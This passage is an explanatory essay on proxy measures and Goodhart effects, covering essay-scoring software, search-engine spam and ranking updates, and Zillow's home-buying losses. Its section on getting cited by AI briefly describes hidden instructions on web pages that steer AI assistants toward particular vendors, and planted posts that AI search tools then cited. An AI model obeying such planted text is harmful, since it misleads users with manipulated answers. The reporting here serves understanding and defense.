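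Perelman agreed that students could not use BABEL in an exam and called the filter a solution to a problem that did not exist. He was more concerned that students would pad their essays and memorize rare words. He also noted that a newer version of e-rater still gave BABEL's essays moderate to high scores when researchers ignored the flag. Nearly all the essays received a 5 on one English-proficiency task.

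Rare words alone may not raise scores much. Cahill and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and 80% to 90% of the scores stayed the same. Perelman objected that 5% is only 10 words in a 200-word essay. The experiment also left length unchanged, and length seems to have mattered more in the BABEL results.

### Coaching and the gap for mainland China

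The clearest sign of trouble in real exams came from mainland China. The table shows average scores on GRE issue essays from 2009 and 2010, as reported by Wendler and Bridgeman.

| Group | Essays | Human rater | e-rater | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 4,005 | 2.96 | 3.41 | +0.45 |
| Taiwan | 672 | 2.76 | 2.73 | −0.03 |
| Korea | 1,008 | 2.81 | 2.84 | +0.03 |
| India | 7,887 | 2.99 | 3.06 | +0.07 |
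| African American | 6,263 | 3.53 | 3.46 | −0.07 |
| White | 56,058 | 4.00 | 3.97 | −0.03 |

African American test takers got somewhat lower scores from e-rater than from human raters on the other GRE task, which asked them to evaluate an argument. In an earlier sample, they averaged 3.1 from e-rater and 3.3 from human raters.

Test takers in mainland China wrote longer essays than average, with more sophisticated vocabulary but also more language errors. ETS had experts rescore 403 of the essays on which e-rater and human raters disagreed most, written by African American test takers and test takers in China and Taiwan. The researchers concluded that e-rater overvalued length, was too lenient about language errors and sometimes undervalued content.

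ETS researchers also suggested that coaching schools in mainland China were teaching students to memorize long passages of correct but generic English. A human rater might recognize that a passage was slightly off topic, while e-rater would reward its grammar and structure. The gap between e-rater and human scores was smaller on the argument task, where a memorized passage is harder to fit in. Perelman suspects that e-rater's failure to detect missing articles such as "a" and "the" also contributed. That probably isn't the main cause, because test takers in Taiwan speak the same language and showed no such gap.

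The gap was already present in essays from 2006 and 2007, before ETS introduced e-rater on the GRE in 2008, so it does not prove that the schools were targeting e-rater. Students may have memorized passages to impress human raters or to save time, and e-rater happened to reward the resulting essays.

Evidence of coaching is more direct for the TOEFL, ETS's test of English as a foreign language. TOEFL Resources' *A few more e-rater notes* explains how teachers "game the system" by giving students a topic sentence about physical health with a blank for the subject. Almost any essay question can lead to an argument about health, so students can prepare much of a paragraph in advance.

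The BABEL filter probably wouldn't catch copied passages, because their sentences make sense. ETS has tried other defenses, including software that looks for passages similar to another test taker's and questions that require a more specific response. These defenses make copying riskier, but a student can still learn to write longer paragraphs and use rarer words in original sentences.

### Human raters have similar faults

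Human raters are an imperfect standard. They also tend to give longer essays higher scores, as Education Week (1995) noted in a report on Page's work. ETS found that adding information about topic-specific vocabulary barely improved its predictions of human scores, and concluded that content had little influence on the raters either. In its 2013 statement *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, the National Council of Teachers of English blames the way testing companies train raters, for example by telling them not to judge whether an essay's facts are accurate. If so, human and software scores may agree closely partly because raters have learned to grade like the software.

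Human raters are also inconsistent, and e-rater is less so. Attali and Burstein compared scores for almost 2,000 school students who had each written two essays. The correlation between a student's two scores was 0.59 with e-rater and 0.58 with the average of two human raters. But a bad measure can be consistent too. In Page's first trial, the correlation between the average word lengths of two essays by the same student was 0.62.

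This defense is therefore strongest when students write for a human reader and the software only has to match the grade a person would give. It weakens once teachers coach students for the software. A person who slightly favors long essays can still lower the grade for repeating a paragraph or avoiding the question, while a scorer that relies on length will reward the extra words.

### How much a human rater protects the score

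The strongest protection is to have a person read every essay. ETS originally used e-rater on the GRE only as a check. If its score was within half a point of the human rater's, the human score stood. Otherwise, a second person read the essay, and ETS averaged the two human scores. ETS expected 41% of issue essays and 47% of argument essays to need a second reader, still a large saving over having two people read every essay.

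Under this system, a student who fooled e-rater gained almost nothing, because only human scores counted. At worst, an inflated e-rater score might agree with an overly generous human score and prevent a second reading.

According to Perelman, ETS was telling applicants by 2020 that it averaged the human and e-rater scores when they closely agreed. This gave students only a small incentive to write for the software. If the two scores still had to be within half a point of each other to be averaged, e-rater could raise an essay's score by at most a quarter of a point above the human rater's.

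ETS had evidence in favor of averaging. It studied 5,950 people who had taken the GRE writing test twice and checked how well each scoring method's score for one sitting predicted their result in the other.

| Scoring method | Predictions within half a point |
|---|---|
| One human rater | 72.9% |
| One human rater, with e-rater as a check | 75.5% |
| Two human raters | 76.6% |
| Average of one human rater and e-rater | 77.7% |

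However, these people took the GRE before e-rater was used in scoring it, so they had little reason to write for e-rater. The advantage might shrink or disappear among students whose teachers had coached them to write for it.

### State tests and language-model graders

Software has more influence over scores when people don't read most of the essays. Texas has used an automated engine to score most written answers on its state tests since 2024, and people rescore about a quarter of them, so a padded but otherwise ordinary answer could receive its final score without anyone reading it. Australia planned to introduce automated scoring in its national school tests by 2020 but postponed it indefinitely after criticism, some of it from Perelman.

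Language models weaken the link between fluent prose and a student's ability, because anyone who can use a chatbot while writing can produce a long, grammatical essay with little effort. In *AI-generated Essays*, Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024) found limitations in how e-rater scored essays that AI had written or heavily influenced, and recommended new features to capture deeper thinking.

A language model can also grade essays. Unlike e-rater, it does not need a fixed list of features, and a capable one would probably recognize BABEL's essays as nonsense. It could still learn to favor length if its developers trained it on scores from graders who favor it, and comparing the model's scores with those graders' scores would not reveal the problem.

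Developers can test whether a program rewards length or vocabulary by changing an answer in ways that should not improve its grade. In one study that Cahill and colleagues describe, researchers tested three short-answer grading programs by lengthening answers, repeating words from the question or adding general academic vocabulary. Some of these simple changes had a large effect, but the effect varied greatly between programs, and the researchers could not predict it from a program's design alone.

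## Search rankings and the pages built to win them

Search engines have the same problem as essay-scoring software, but on a much larger scale, because millions of website owners earn money from a high ranking. A search engine is supposed to show people the pages that will help them most. It can't measure helpfulness directly, so it relies on things it can record, such as the words on a page, the links to it and the results people click.

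Search engine optimization (SEO) is the work of raising a page's position in search results. Google (2012) encourages some of it, such as using the words that ordinary people search for instead of industry jargon. Other techniques raise a page's rank without making it more useful.

### PageRank

Sergey Brin and Larry Page, who designed Google as students at Stanford, complained in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998) that search engines based on matching keywords returned too much junk. In November 1997, only one of the top four commercial search engines listed itself in its first ten results for its own name. Site owners were also filling pages with text visible only to search engines.

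Their alternative, PageRank, treats each link as a vote for the page it leads to. The rank of page A is:

PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × [PR(T₁)/C(T₁) + … + PR(Tₙ)/C(Tₙ)]

T₁ to Tₙ are the pages that link to A, C is the number of links on each of those pages, and d is usually 0.85. A link counts for more if it comes from a page with a high rank, and for less if that page links to many others. The formula also describes a web surfer who follows a random link 85% of the time and otherwise jumps to a random page. Pages where the surfer would spend more time rank higher.

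Suppose the web has three pages. A cooking guide and a news site link to each other, and a knife shop links to the guide. No page links to the shop, so its rank is 0.15. The news site's rank is about 1.39, so the guide's rank is 0.15 + 0.85 × (1.39 + 0.15), or about 1.46. The guide's and the news site's ranks depend on each other, so the software starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until the ranks barely change.

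The shop's owner now creates five new pages that link only to the shop, and replaces the shop's link to the guide with links to those five pages.

| Page | Original rank | Rank after the owner adds five pages |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking guide | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| News site | 1.39 | 1.00 |
| Knife shop | 0.15 | 2.84 |

The shop moves from last place to first without a vote from anyone else, and two extra pages would have been enough. *A Survey on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web* (2019) calls such a group of pages a link farm. On the real web a farm must be much larger to compete with popular sites, but new pages cost almost nothing to make.

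### Links for sale

Links were good evidence of quality when nobody was rewarded for making them. People linked to pages they thought others should see, and each link took a little effort. Cutts led Google's work against webspam, which is pages and links designed to manipulate rankings. In *The role of humans in Google search*, he described links as one way ordinary people's decisions help Google judge a page's importance.

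Once links affected rankings, they were worth money. Site owners bought them, traded them and posted them in the comments on other people's blogs. This is adversarial Goodhart, in which people with other aims exploit a proxy because it is in use. In 2005 Google and other search engines introduced a tag called "nofollow", which let blog owners mark links that should not count toward rankings.

Well-known companies also benefited from paid links. In February 2011 The New York Times reported that the retailer J.C. Penney had ranked at or near the top for searches such as "dresses" and "area rugs" with the help of links on about 2,000 pages, many on unrelated sites. After Google penalized it, Penney fell from first to 71st for "Samsonite carry on luggage" within hours. Penney denied authorizing the links.

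In April 2012, Google responded more broadly with an update known as Penguin, which lowered the rank of sites that used link schemes or stuffed pages with keywords. Google estimated that an ordinary user might notice the change in 3.1% of English queries and 5% of Polish ones, since Polish results contained more spam. It would not reveal which signals it used, because doing so would help people get around them. According to *Penguin 2.0 rolled out today* (Cutts, 2013), a second version affected about 2.3% of English queries in the United States. Bad links could now hurt a site, so Google also gave owners a tool to disown unwanted links.

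### Content farms and the Panda update

A site could also rank well by publishing a page for every phrase people searched for. Demand Media, founded in 2006, used software to find popular search terms and estimate what advertisers would pay to appear beside an article on each one, according to Poynter (2009). Freelancers then wrote the articles for about $15 to $20 each. The articles included instructions for putting on a Speedo, and an analyst quoted in *Analysts like Demand Media. Its writers?* (Mangalindan, 2011) said the company had produced two million of them in a year.

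Demand Media's articles closely matched search queries, which was most of what a search engine could check. In mid-2010, about 40% of page views on the company's sites came from search engines, according to its stock market filing, quoted in Search Engine Land's *Demand Media's IPO*.

In February 2011 Google released an update, codenamed Panda, to demote sites that copied other sites or offered little of value. Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) reported that the update noticeably affected 11.8% of queries. Google also compared the results with data from a recently released browser extension that let people block sites from their search results. It had not used this data to build the update, yet Panda demoted 84% of the several dozen sites that people blocked most.

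Two months later, Google (2011) began using data on blocked sites in its rankings in high-confidence cases. This may have improved the results, but it also made the data less useful as an independent check. People who wanted to harm a competitor now had a reason to block its site.

The first version of Panda did not harm its most famous target, Demand Media's main site eHow, though eHow's rival Mahalo lost ground, according to measurements cited in *Who got knocked in Google's algorithm update?* (Weintraub, 2011). Later changes affected eHow, which had many articles on the same topics. Its US audience fell from 70.5 million visitors in March 2011 to 46.3 million in September 2013, according to the Benton Institute's *Demand Media's eHow Learns Hard Lessons*. Demand Media cut assignments to its freelancers and promised to focus on quality.

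### "Helpful content" and the publishers who lost traffic

In August 2022 Google introduced the helpful content update, aimed at pages written mainly to rank well. Search Engine Roundtable reported that it applied to whole sites, so if a site had many unhelpful pages, its good pages could lose traffic too. This made it harder to hide bad pages among good ones, but it also made any mistake by Google much more harmful to the site's owner.

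Google made this system part of its main ranking software in March 2024 and added three spam policies, covering mass-produced pages, expired web addresses that spammers buy for their old reputation, and "site reputation abuse", in which a respected site hosts unrelated pages that rank well because of its name. Google expected the changes to reduce low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 40%, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google March 2024 Core Update*. Google later put the reduction at 45%. It has not published the data behind either figure, so outsiders can't check how it decided what was low-quality.

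Some of the sites that lost traffic seem to have been doing what Google asked. HouseFresh, a small site that buys and tests air purifiers, reported in 2024 that it had lost 91% of its search traffic. Its editors complained that large magazines outranked it with recommendations for products they had not tested. Owners are not neutral judges of their own sites, and a page can fall in the rankings because better ones appear. But Google invited about 20 affected publishers to its headquarters that October, and several later wrote that staff had told them their sites were not at fault.

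News publishers often host coupons or product recommendations from commercial partners. Some say these pages are a legitimate source of income and that Google now demotes them under its site reputation policy. The European Commission opened an investigation into these demotions in November 2025.

### A year of product-review searches

*Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known independent study of search spam. The researchers repeatedly collected the top 20 results for 7,392 searches, such as "best headphones" and "best anvils", between August 2022 and September 2023. They used Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which shows Google's results, with ChatNoir, a simple research search engine, as a baseline.

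Many review sites earn a commission when a reader follows one of their links to a store and buys something. These affiliate links give a site a reason to win clicks whether or not it has tested the products.

| Source of pages | Share with affiliate links |
|---|---|
| Startpage (Google) | 29% |
| Bing | 42% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% |
| ChatNoir | 18% |
| Large sample of the web | 2.35% |

Higher-ranked pages had more affiliate links on average, and their text was more repetitive. These patterns are very strong in the averages for each position, but they do not predict the rank of an individual page. The gap between Google and the baseline also partly reflects Google's success at finding reviews, the target of the searches. Startpage's share of pages with affiliate links was 1.6 times ChatNoir's, but its share of reviews was also 1.4 times as large.

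Google's updates removed some spam sites and reduced the number of affiliate links, but Bevendorff and colleagues found that most of these gains were short-lived. Affiliate pages slowly recovered between updates. Over the year, Google's results improved somewhat on affiliate spam, but the text of the pages returned by all three commercial search engines became more repetitive.

The study did not quite confirm that Google was getting worse, though headlines said it had. In Gizmodo's *You're Not Imagining It*, a Google spokesperson said that the study looked narrowly at product reviews and did not reflect the billions of other searches people make, and noted that it had found Google improving and ahead of its rivals. Both points are fair, but product reviews are a good place to look for spam because spam pays best there.

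### Machine-written pages

Chatbots have made it far cheaper to do what Demand Media did with freelancers. Estimates of how much of the web is now AI-written depend heavily on what counts as AI-written. Ahrefs, an SEO software company, ran a detector on 900,000 pages that were new in April 2025. It found some AI-written text on 74% of them, and 2.5% appeared to be entirely AI-written. Graphite, a search marketing firm, estimated in 2025 that AI had produced about half of new articles.

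AI-written articles seem to do much worse in search. Graphite found that people had written about 86% of the articles that ranked in Google. This suggests that Google filters out much AI-written text, but many of the ranked articles date from before chatbots existed. Detectors also make mistakes, especially when a person has edited the text. Neither study measured whether the pages were useful, which doesn't depend only on whether a person or an AI wrote them.

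Google continues to act against mass-produced pages. Its August 2026 spam update reportedly focused on them (Montti, 2026, *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content*). However, *Google Research Shows How AI Spam Can Be Detected* (Montti, June 2026) describes work by Google researchers suggesting that filters that judge only a page's content may no longer be enough.

### Clicks and the number of searches

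The US government's antitrust case against Google, which the company lost in August 2024, revealed much more about how Google ranks pages. Pandu Nayak, a Google vice president, testified that a system called Navboost uses 13 months of data on what people clicked after searching. In a 2016 presentation that became a trial exhibit, Google engineer Eric Lehman told colleagues that Google could barely understand documents directly, so it relied on how people reacted to them.

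Clicks come from people looking for something, so they can be better evidence than links that a site owner bought. But misleading titles also attract clicks, as YouTube found, and site owners can pay people or use software to click on their pages. Google can reduce these problems by checking whether searchers quickly return to the results, but a person may stay on a page longer because the answer is at the bottom.

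The trial also exposed a dispute about how Google should judge its success. In 2019 the number of searches was growing more slowly than the company wanted, and managers responsible for advertising revenue pressed the search team to increase it. Ben Gomes, then head of search, objected to using the number of searches as a measure of success. In an email, he pointed out that engineers could easily raise the number by turning off spelling correction or ranking improvements. People would then have to search again to find what they wanted.

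The emails do not show that Google did this. But Gomes was right about the measure, as experiments at Bing have also shown. Revenue is no more reliable. The judge, Amit Mehta, found that Google had concluded from a 2020 study that it would not lose search revenue if it made its results significantly worse. Mehta treated this as a sign of monopoly power, since dissatisfied users had few good alternatives.

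### Paid raters

Google also has a measure that site owners cannot directly influence. It pays about 16,000 people, through contractors, to rate search results using detailed guidelines. They separately rate how well a result meets the searcher's needs and how trustworthy and well made the page is.

Google uses raters' scores to compare versions of its ranking software, not to change the rank of the pages they rate. For example, it can take a sample of queries, have people rate the results from the current version and a proposed one, and see which scores higher. A site owner does not know which queries are in the sample, and bribing or fooling one rater would achieve very little.

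Site owners can still influence the ratings indirectly. Google publishes the guidelines, so anyone can add the features that raters look for, such as a detailed author biography. A rater with a few minutes to spend on a page may not be able to tell whether the author exists or has tested the product.

Raters also make systematic mistakes. Collins, summarizing a 2016 talk by the Google engineer Paul Haahr, reports that raters get excited about certain features even when those features add no value. Haahr's example was a search for "Texas farm fertilizer", which is a brand name. Raters liked a map showing the manufacturer's headquarters, although hardly anyone buying fertilizer would want to go there.

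A more serious failure occurred during the rise of content farms. Haahr said that between 2009 and 2011 Google received many complaints about low-quality pages while its ratings kept improving. Raters were judging relevance, and a shallow article written to match a query is still highly relevant to it. Using independent raters had protected the measure from manipulation, but they could not reveal a problem Google had not asked them about. Google responded by having raters assess quality separately.

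### Getting cited by AI

Many people now read an AI-written answer instead of a list of search results. Site owners therefore want AI systems to cite their pages or recommend their products, and an industry called generative engine optimization, or GEO, advises them. *What Drives AI Citations* (2026) lists the industry's usual advice, such as adding question-and-answer sections, summary boxes and information about authors. The paper's dataset of 143,249 answers to questions about US home internet contains 396,188 citations, an average of fewer than three per answer, so a page that would once have appeared seventh in a list of results may now not appear at all.

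*From Experience to Skill* (2026) describes how to test whether an edit to a page works while holding everything else fixed. Researchers save the list of pages that a search returned for a question and have the AI system write an answer from them. They then replace one page with an edited version, get a second answer, and compare how prominently each answer uses that page.

Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), who introduced the term GEO, tested nine kinds of page edits on a benchmark of 10,000 queries. Adding quotations, statistics or references to sources increased a page's visibility by up to about 40%, while the old trick of repeating keywords did little. Citing more sources more than doubled the visibility of pages ranked fifth in the search results but reduced that of pages ranked first by about 30%. These additions can make a page more informative, but the experiment measured only how much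 of the answer drew on the page, not whether the answer became more accurate.

Such tests probably overstate what a site owner would gain in practice. They start with pages that a search has already found, whereas a real page must first be retrieved. Much of the advantage should also disappear if every competitor makes the same edits.

*AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers invented a concept and posted about it on sites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools were citing it within a week, but most attempts on other topics failed. One likely reason is that the planted posts were the only information available about the invented concept. The greatest risk may therefore be for new products, obscure people and other subjects that few reliable sites cover.

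Some site owners give instructions directly to AI systems. Virji (2026), in *The Grounding Wars Are Coming*, describes hidden instructions that steer AI assistants toward particular vendors without the user's knowledge. Nestaas and colleagues (2024) showed that such attacks worked on the AI search tools of Bing and Perplexity. They also pointed out that every seller has a reason to use these attacks, although the answers get worse for everyone if all sellers do.

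Google's May 2026 update extended its spam rules to its AI-written answers, according to *Google AI Spam Policy* (Corbeels, 2026). In *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, Southern (2026) uses a Cornell Tech paper to explain why the rules will be difficult to enforce.

*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) proposes another defense, in which the AI system sorts search results before it writes an answer. It uses lessons from earlier cases and the text of the results to decide whether to use each one as evidence, keep it only as a fallback, or leave it out. The site owner wrote that text, so a page that imitates a reliable source well enough could still get through.

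## Zillow's price estimates and the sellers who accepted them

Homeowners could ask Zillow, a US real estate website, what it would pay for their home and accept only if the offer was good. Unlike site owners who buy links to fool Google, they did not have to deceive anyone. A buyer whose offers sellers can turn down gets too many of the homes it has overvalued, even if its estimates are right on average.

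Zillow's home-buying business, Zillow Offers, lost $881 million in 2021, and the company closed it. This selection problem may have contributed, but Zillow also raised its offers and bought far more homes just before price growth slowed.

### How Zillow Offers worked

Zillow has published computer estimates of home values, called Zestimates, since 2006. In 2018 it began buying homes. When an owner asked for an offer, Zillow estimated what the home would sell for and offered cash. If the owner accepted, Zillow repaired the home and resold it. Companies that do this are called iBuyers, or instant buyers.

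Rich Barton, Zillow's co-founder and chief executive, said the company aimed to be a market maker, a dealer that earns a small margin on each trade instead of betting on rising prices. While the business grew, Zillow wanted to stay within 2% of breaking even on the average home. Zillow (2021) told investors that this required predicting prices three to six months ahead.

Zillow's proxy was a home's predicted resale price, and its goal was profit on the homes whose owners accepted its offers. Only about 10% of the serious sellers who requested an offer sold to Zillow.

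### When sellers know more than the model

Adverse selection occurs when one side of a deal knows more than the other and accepts mainly the deals that are bad for the other side. A homeowner knows whether the basement is damp or a neighbor is noisy, and can ask an agent what the home would sell for.

Suppose Zillow makes offers on many homes that are each worth $300,000. Its errors follow a bell curve, averaging zero with a standard deviation of 5%, or $15,000. Every owner knows the true value and accepts only an offer at or above it, so half the owners accept. The average of the upper half of a bell curve is about 0.8 standard deviations above the middle, so Zillow overpays by an average of 0.8 × 5%, or about 4% ($12,000), on the homes it buys.

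Zillow can protect itself by offering less or charging a fee, which has the same effect on the seller. It also benefits if sellers will give up some money to avoid months of viewings. The table shows how both factors change the result, before repair and resale costs.

| Standard deviation of errors | Discount or fee | What a quick sale is worth to the seller | Owners who accept | Zillow's average result per home |
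|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | Nothing | 50% | −$12,000 |
| 5% | 5% | Nothing | 16% | −$7,900 |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 50% | +$3,000 |
| 10% | 5% | 5% | 50% | −$8,900 |

If sellers care only about price, Zillow cannot make a profit just by offering less than its estimates, because sellers will still accept only when the offer is more than the home is worth. Zillow makes money only if sellers will take a lower price for a quick sale and its estimates are accurate enough.

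The model is equally accurate in the top three rows, but the result ranges from a $12,000 loss to a $3,000 gain. Errors across all homes would average zero in every row, so Zillow would have to measure errors on the homes it bought to find the problem.

According to Zillow's *Form 10-K* for 2021, the Zestimate had a median error of 2.65% for homes listed for sale and 7.26% for unlisted homes. If the errors followed a bell curve, these figures would correspond to standard deviations of about 4% and 11%. Many people who want an instant offer have not listed their home, so the error for unlisted homes may be more relevant. However, Zillow's offers used input from pricing analysts as well as the Zestimate.

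### Evidence from other instant buyers' trades

*Why is Intermediating Houses So Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2022) studied iBuyers' purchases and sales. The companies resold homes quickly and earned a spread of about 5% between buying and selling prices. A simple statistical model based on a home's characteristics explained their prices well, which suggests that the companies relied on algorithms. They also kept to markets where homes sold easily and automated estimates had small errors, as companies worried about adverse selection would.

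An iBuyer that makes fast offers has little time to discover what is wrong with a home. In an article for Columbia Business School, one of the researchers writes that a valuation error just above 5% can attract owners of problematic or overpriced homes. The iBuyer's losses then rise and its market share collapses. Buchak and colleagues suggest that dealers are more common in the car market than in the housing market partly because cars are more alike and easier to price.

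The researchers predicted the collapse at 5% using an economic model and did not observe it at Zillow. Their data covered 2013 to 2018, according to Stanford GSB, and ended before Zillow's rapid expansion. The study is good evidence that adverse selection limits this kind of business, but it can't show how much Zillow lost to it in 2021.

### From record purchases to closure

Zillow bought 3,805 homes in the second quarter of 2021, more than twice as many as in the first. On the homes it sold that quarter, it earned an average of 5.76% of the sale price before interest, above its intended limit of 2%.

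Zillow responded by making its offers more generous. In Zillow's *Z Q2 2021 Earnings Call* (2021), Barton told investors that the company had been testing how sellers responded to price, and that many more accepted as its offers improved. He expected the profit on new purchases to fall toward the target range. Allen Parker, the chief financial officer, credited the stronger offers to better pricing models, including a new neural-network version of the Zestimate.

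In the third quarter, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). On October 18 it stopped making new purchases for the rest of the year, blaming a renovation backlog. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that Zillow was trying to sell about 7,000 homes to institutional investors for roughly $2.8 billion (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021).

On November 2, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It reduced the recorded value of its homes by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. Zillow owned roughly 10,000 homes at the time, so the write-down came to about $30,000 per home. The calculation also subtracted the expected cost of selling each home, so not all of that was overpayment.

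Zillow had expected to write down another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter. The actual write-down was $93 million, which Zillow (2022) attributed to homes selling for more than it had predicted. It sold 8,353 homes that quarter at an average loss of $24,738 each before interest, or about 6% of the sale price. Over the whole year it sold 15,436 homes and wrote down $408 million.

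Home sales also made Zillow look larger than ever. Its total revenue rose from $3.3 billion in 2020 to $8.1 billion in 2021, which put it on the Fortune 500 for the first time, as Fortune (2022) reported. The company as a whole lost $528 million that year.

### The number of purchases as a second proxy

Zillow publicly aimed to buy 5,000 homes a month. It believed the business would become consistently profitable only at large scale, and its accounts partly support that view. Its home-buying segment lost about $118 million before tax in the first half of 2021, although the homes it sold in the second quarter were individually profitable. More sales would have spread the fixed costs over more homes.

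The number of homes a company buys is a poor proxy for its future profit, because it can always buy more by paying more for them. Investors who later sued Zillow alleged that it did this. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, summarizes their complaint, which describes a program called Project Ketchup that was meant to help Zillow catch up with its competitors. The investors said managers added as much as 7% to the prices the algorithm had set.

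These are allegations, not findings by the court. Zillow's public statements confirm that it made stronger offers and wanted to buy faster, but not that managers overrode the algorithm.

If the allegation is true, much of the overpayment came from people rather than the model. In the profitable row of the table, adding 7% of each home's value to every offer would raise the acceptance rate from 50% to 92% and turn the $3,000 gain into a loss of about $8,400. Adverse selection would weaken because nearly every owner would accept, so the average valuation error on purchased homes would fall from 4% to 0.8%.

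### What caused the losses

Zillow's own explanation was that it could not predict prices. Parker said its models had failed to keep up with rapid price growth early in the year, and that growth then slowed sharply. Such errors could be expensive even while prices were rising. If Zillow paid $300,000 for a home expecting prices to rise 6% before it resold, and they rose only 1%, it would get $15,000 less than planned, whether or not the seller knew something Zillow didn't.

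The fourth-quarter results support this explanation. Zillow's forecasts were too optimistic in the summer and too pessimistic in November, whereas adverse selection would push errors on purchased homes in one direction.

The slowdown in the wider market is harder to judge. According to Bank of America figures in Fortune (2021), annual growth in sales of homes priced between $250,000 and $500,000 fell from 48% in May to about 3%. These figures track the number of sales rather than prices, and May's growth was unusually high because the pandemic had frozen the market a year earlier.

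Renovation delays made matters worse by leaving Zillow exposed to price changes for longer, and they were the main reason its third-quarter revenue fell short. The investors alleged that Zillow had partly caused the backlog by cutting contractors' pay and the amount of work on each home, which led many of them to turn down its jobs. But delays alone can't explain why Zillow paid too much, and the homes it sold in the fourth quarter still lost money.

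Adverse selection probably added to the losses, but it is unlikely to explain the sudden change by itself, because owners also knew more than Zillow in the spring, when it was earning nearly 6% per home. Rising prices could have hidden the problem then, since a home that Zillow overvalued by 4% still made money if the market rose 8% before the resale. The effect may have grown as the market cooled, if owners noticed the change before Zillow's model reflected it and accepted offers based on old prices.

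The public evidence therefore shows that delays alone can't explain the loss. It is consistent with a combination of higher offers, faster buying and a bad forecast, but it can't show how much of the loss came from adverse selection and how much from managers' decisions.

Zillow could use its own records to estimate how much weak house prices, adverse selection and managers' increases to its offers each contributed to its losses. Many owners who rejected an offer later sold to someone else. If weak prices were the only problem, those homes would also have sold for less than Zillow predicted. If adverse selection was to blame, they would have sold for more, relative to Zillow's estimates, than the homes it bought. Comparing the algorithm's original prices with the final offers would show how much managers had added.

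### Competitors that stayed

Two other iBuyers, Opendoor and Offerpad, continued buying homes after Zillow left, so the slowdown in the housing market did not force every company out. Barton told investors that Zillow could probably have solved its forecasting problems in most markets, but that the business might need to be 10 or 20 times larger to compete. He did not want to risk the money that growth would require when Zillow already had a profitable advertising business.

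Opendoor stayed in the business but has struggled. In the second quarter of 2026, its revenue fell 43.7% from a year earlier to $883 million, and it sold 1,960 fewer homes, according to StockStory's *Opendoor (NASDAQ:OPEN) Reports Sales Below Analyst Estimates In Q2 CY2026 Earnings* (2026). It was still losing money. Its shares fell 13%, to $1.56, after it filed its third-quarter results in November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Opendoor Technologies (OPEN) Drops 13% After Q3 2026 Earnings Filing* (2026).

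Opendoor's difficulties make Zillow's decision to leave iBuying look more reasonable, but they do not show that adverse selection is the reason iBuyers struggle. Fewer sales and high fixed costs could produce similar losses even if a company valued every home correctly.

### The investors' lawsuit

Zillow's shares fell 32% over two days in November 2021, and investors sued that month. They said executives had described Zillow Offers too positively and hidden the real reasons for its growth. Zillow denied fraud and argued that it had warned from the start of the risks of mispricing homes.

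The district court allowed the case to proceed in 2022 and let the investors sue as a group in 2024. The Ninth Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, upheld the 2024 decision, and the Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal in October 2026. Later that month Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million to settle the case (Stempel, 2026, *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*). Insurance will cover about $48 million of the payment. Zillow did not admit wrongdoing, and a judge must approve the settlement.

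A judge had scheduled the trial for September 2027, according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*. The trial would test the claims about Project Ketchup and might make public how Zillow set its offers, but it will not take place if the judge approves the settlement.

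## What kind of failure each case was

Impact Pro's scores were biased because care for Black patients cost less, not because anyone gamed them, so a defense against gaming would not have helped those patients. Yet writers often group failures like these under one name. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), for example, discusses YouTube, Facebook and health-care costs together as "proxy gaming".

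The table gives each case its closest label. "Measurement error", which is not one of the four Goodhart types, means the proxy differed systematically from the goal before anyone acted on it. The last column is a matter of degree. Braganza (2022) points out in *Proxyeconomics* that people build proxies with limited time and money, so a perfect match with the goal is unlikely.

| Case | Goal | Proxy | Who applied the pressure | Main type | Already poor before use? |
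|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact Pro | Find the sickest patients | Predicted cost | The hospital, by picking the highest scores | Measurement error | Yes |
| Robodebt | Recover real overpayments | Averaged yearly income | The department, by billing apparent debts | Measurement error | Yes |
| Policing | Locate crime and judge who will reoffend | Recorded incidents and arrests | Police, by patrolling where the records pointed | Measurement error, plus a causal loop | Yes |
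| YouTube | Satisfied viewers | Clicks, then watch time | Ranking software, then creators | Regressional and extremal | Partly |
| Social feeds | Posts people value | Weighted likes, comments and reactions | Ranking software, then publishers and parties | Regressional and extremal | Partly, especially comments and angry reactions |
| Chatbots | Answers that help | User and rater approval | Training software | Extremal | Slightly |
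| Essay scoring | Good writing | Length, vocabulary and similar features | Students and coaches | Adversarial | Partly |
| Search | Helpful pages | Links, keywords and clicks | Site owners | Adversarial | No, in the case of links |
| Zillow | Profit on the homes it bought | Predicted resale price | Homeowners, by choosing which offers to accept | Regressional, made worse by sellers | No, but noisy |

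### Measures that were wrong from the start

Under Manheim and Garrabrant's strict definition, a failure is a Goodhart effect only if optimization causes the relationship between proxy and goal to collapse. One way to apply this is to ask whether the proxy would have misled someone who read it without acting on it.

The gap between medical cost and health need would have existed even if the hospital had never used the score, because unequal care caused it. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) defines a label as biased if even the best possible model of it, one that knows each person's group, gives equal scores to people in different groups whose true outcomes differ on average. This definition doesn't mention selection, so the hospital could have doubled the number of places in its program without removing the bias.

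Averaged income fails the same test, because the arithmetic was as wrong for one person as for hundreds of thousands. Robodebt did involve some selection, since the department billed only people who appeared to owe money, and an honest person was much more likely to seem to if averaging had erred against them. This regressional effect made an already bad measure more harmful.

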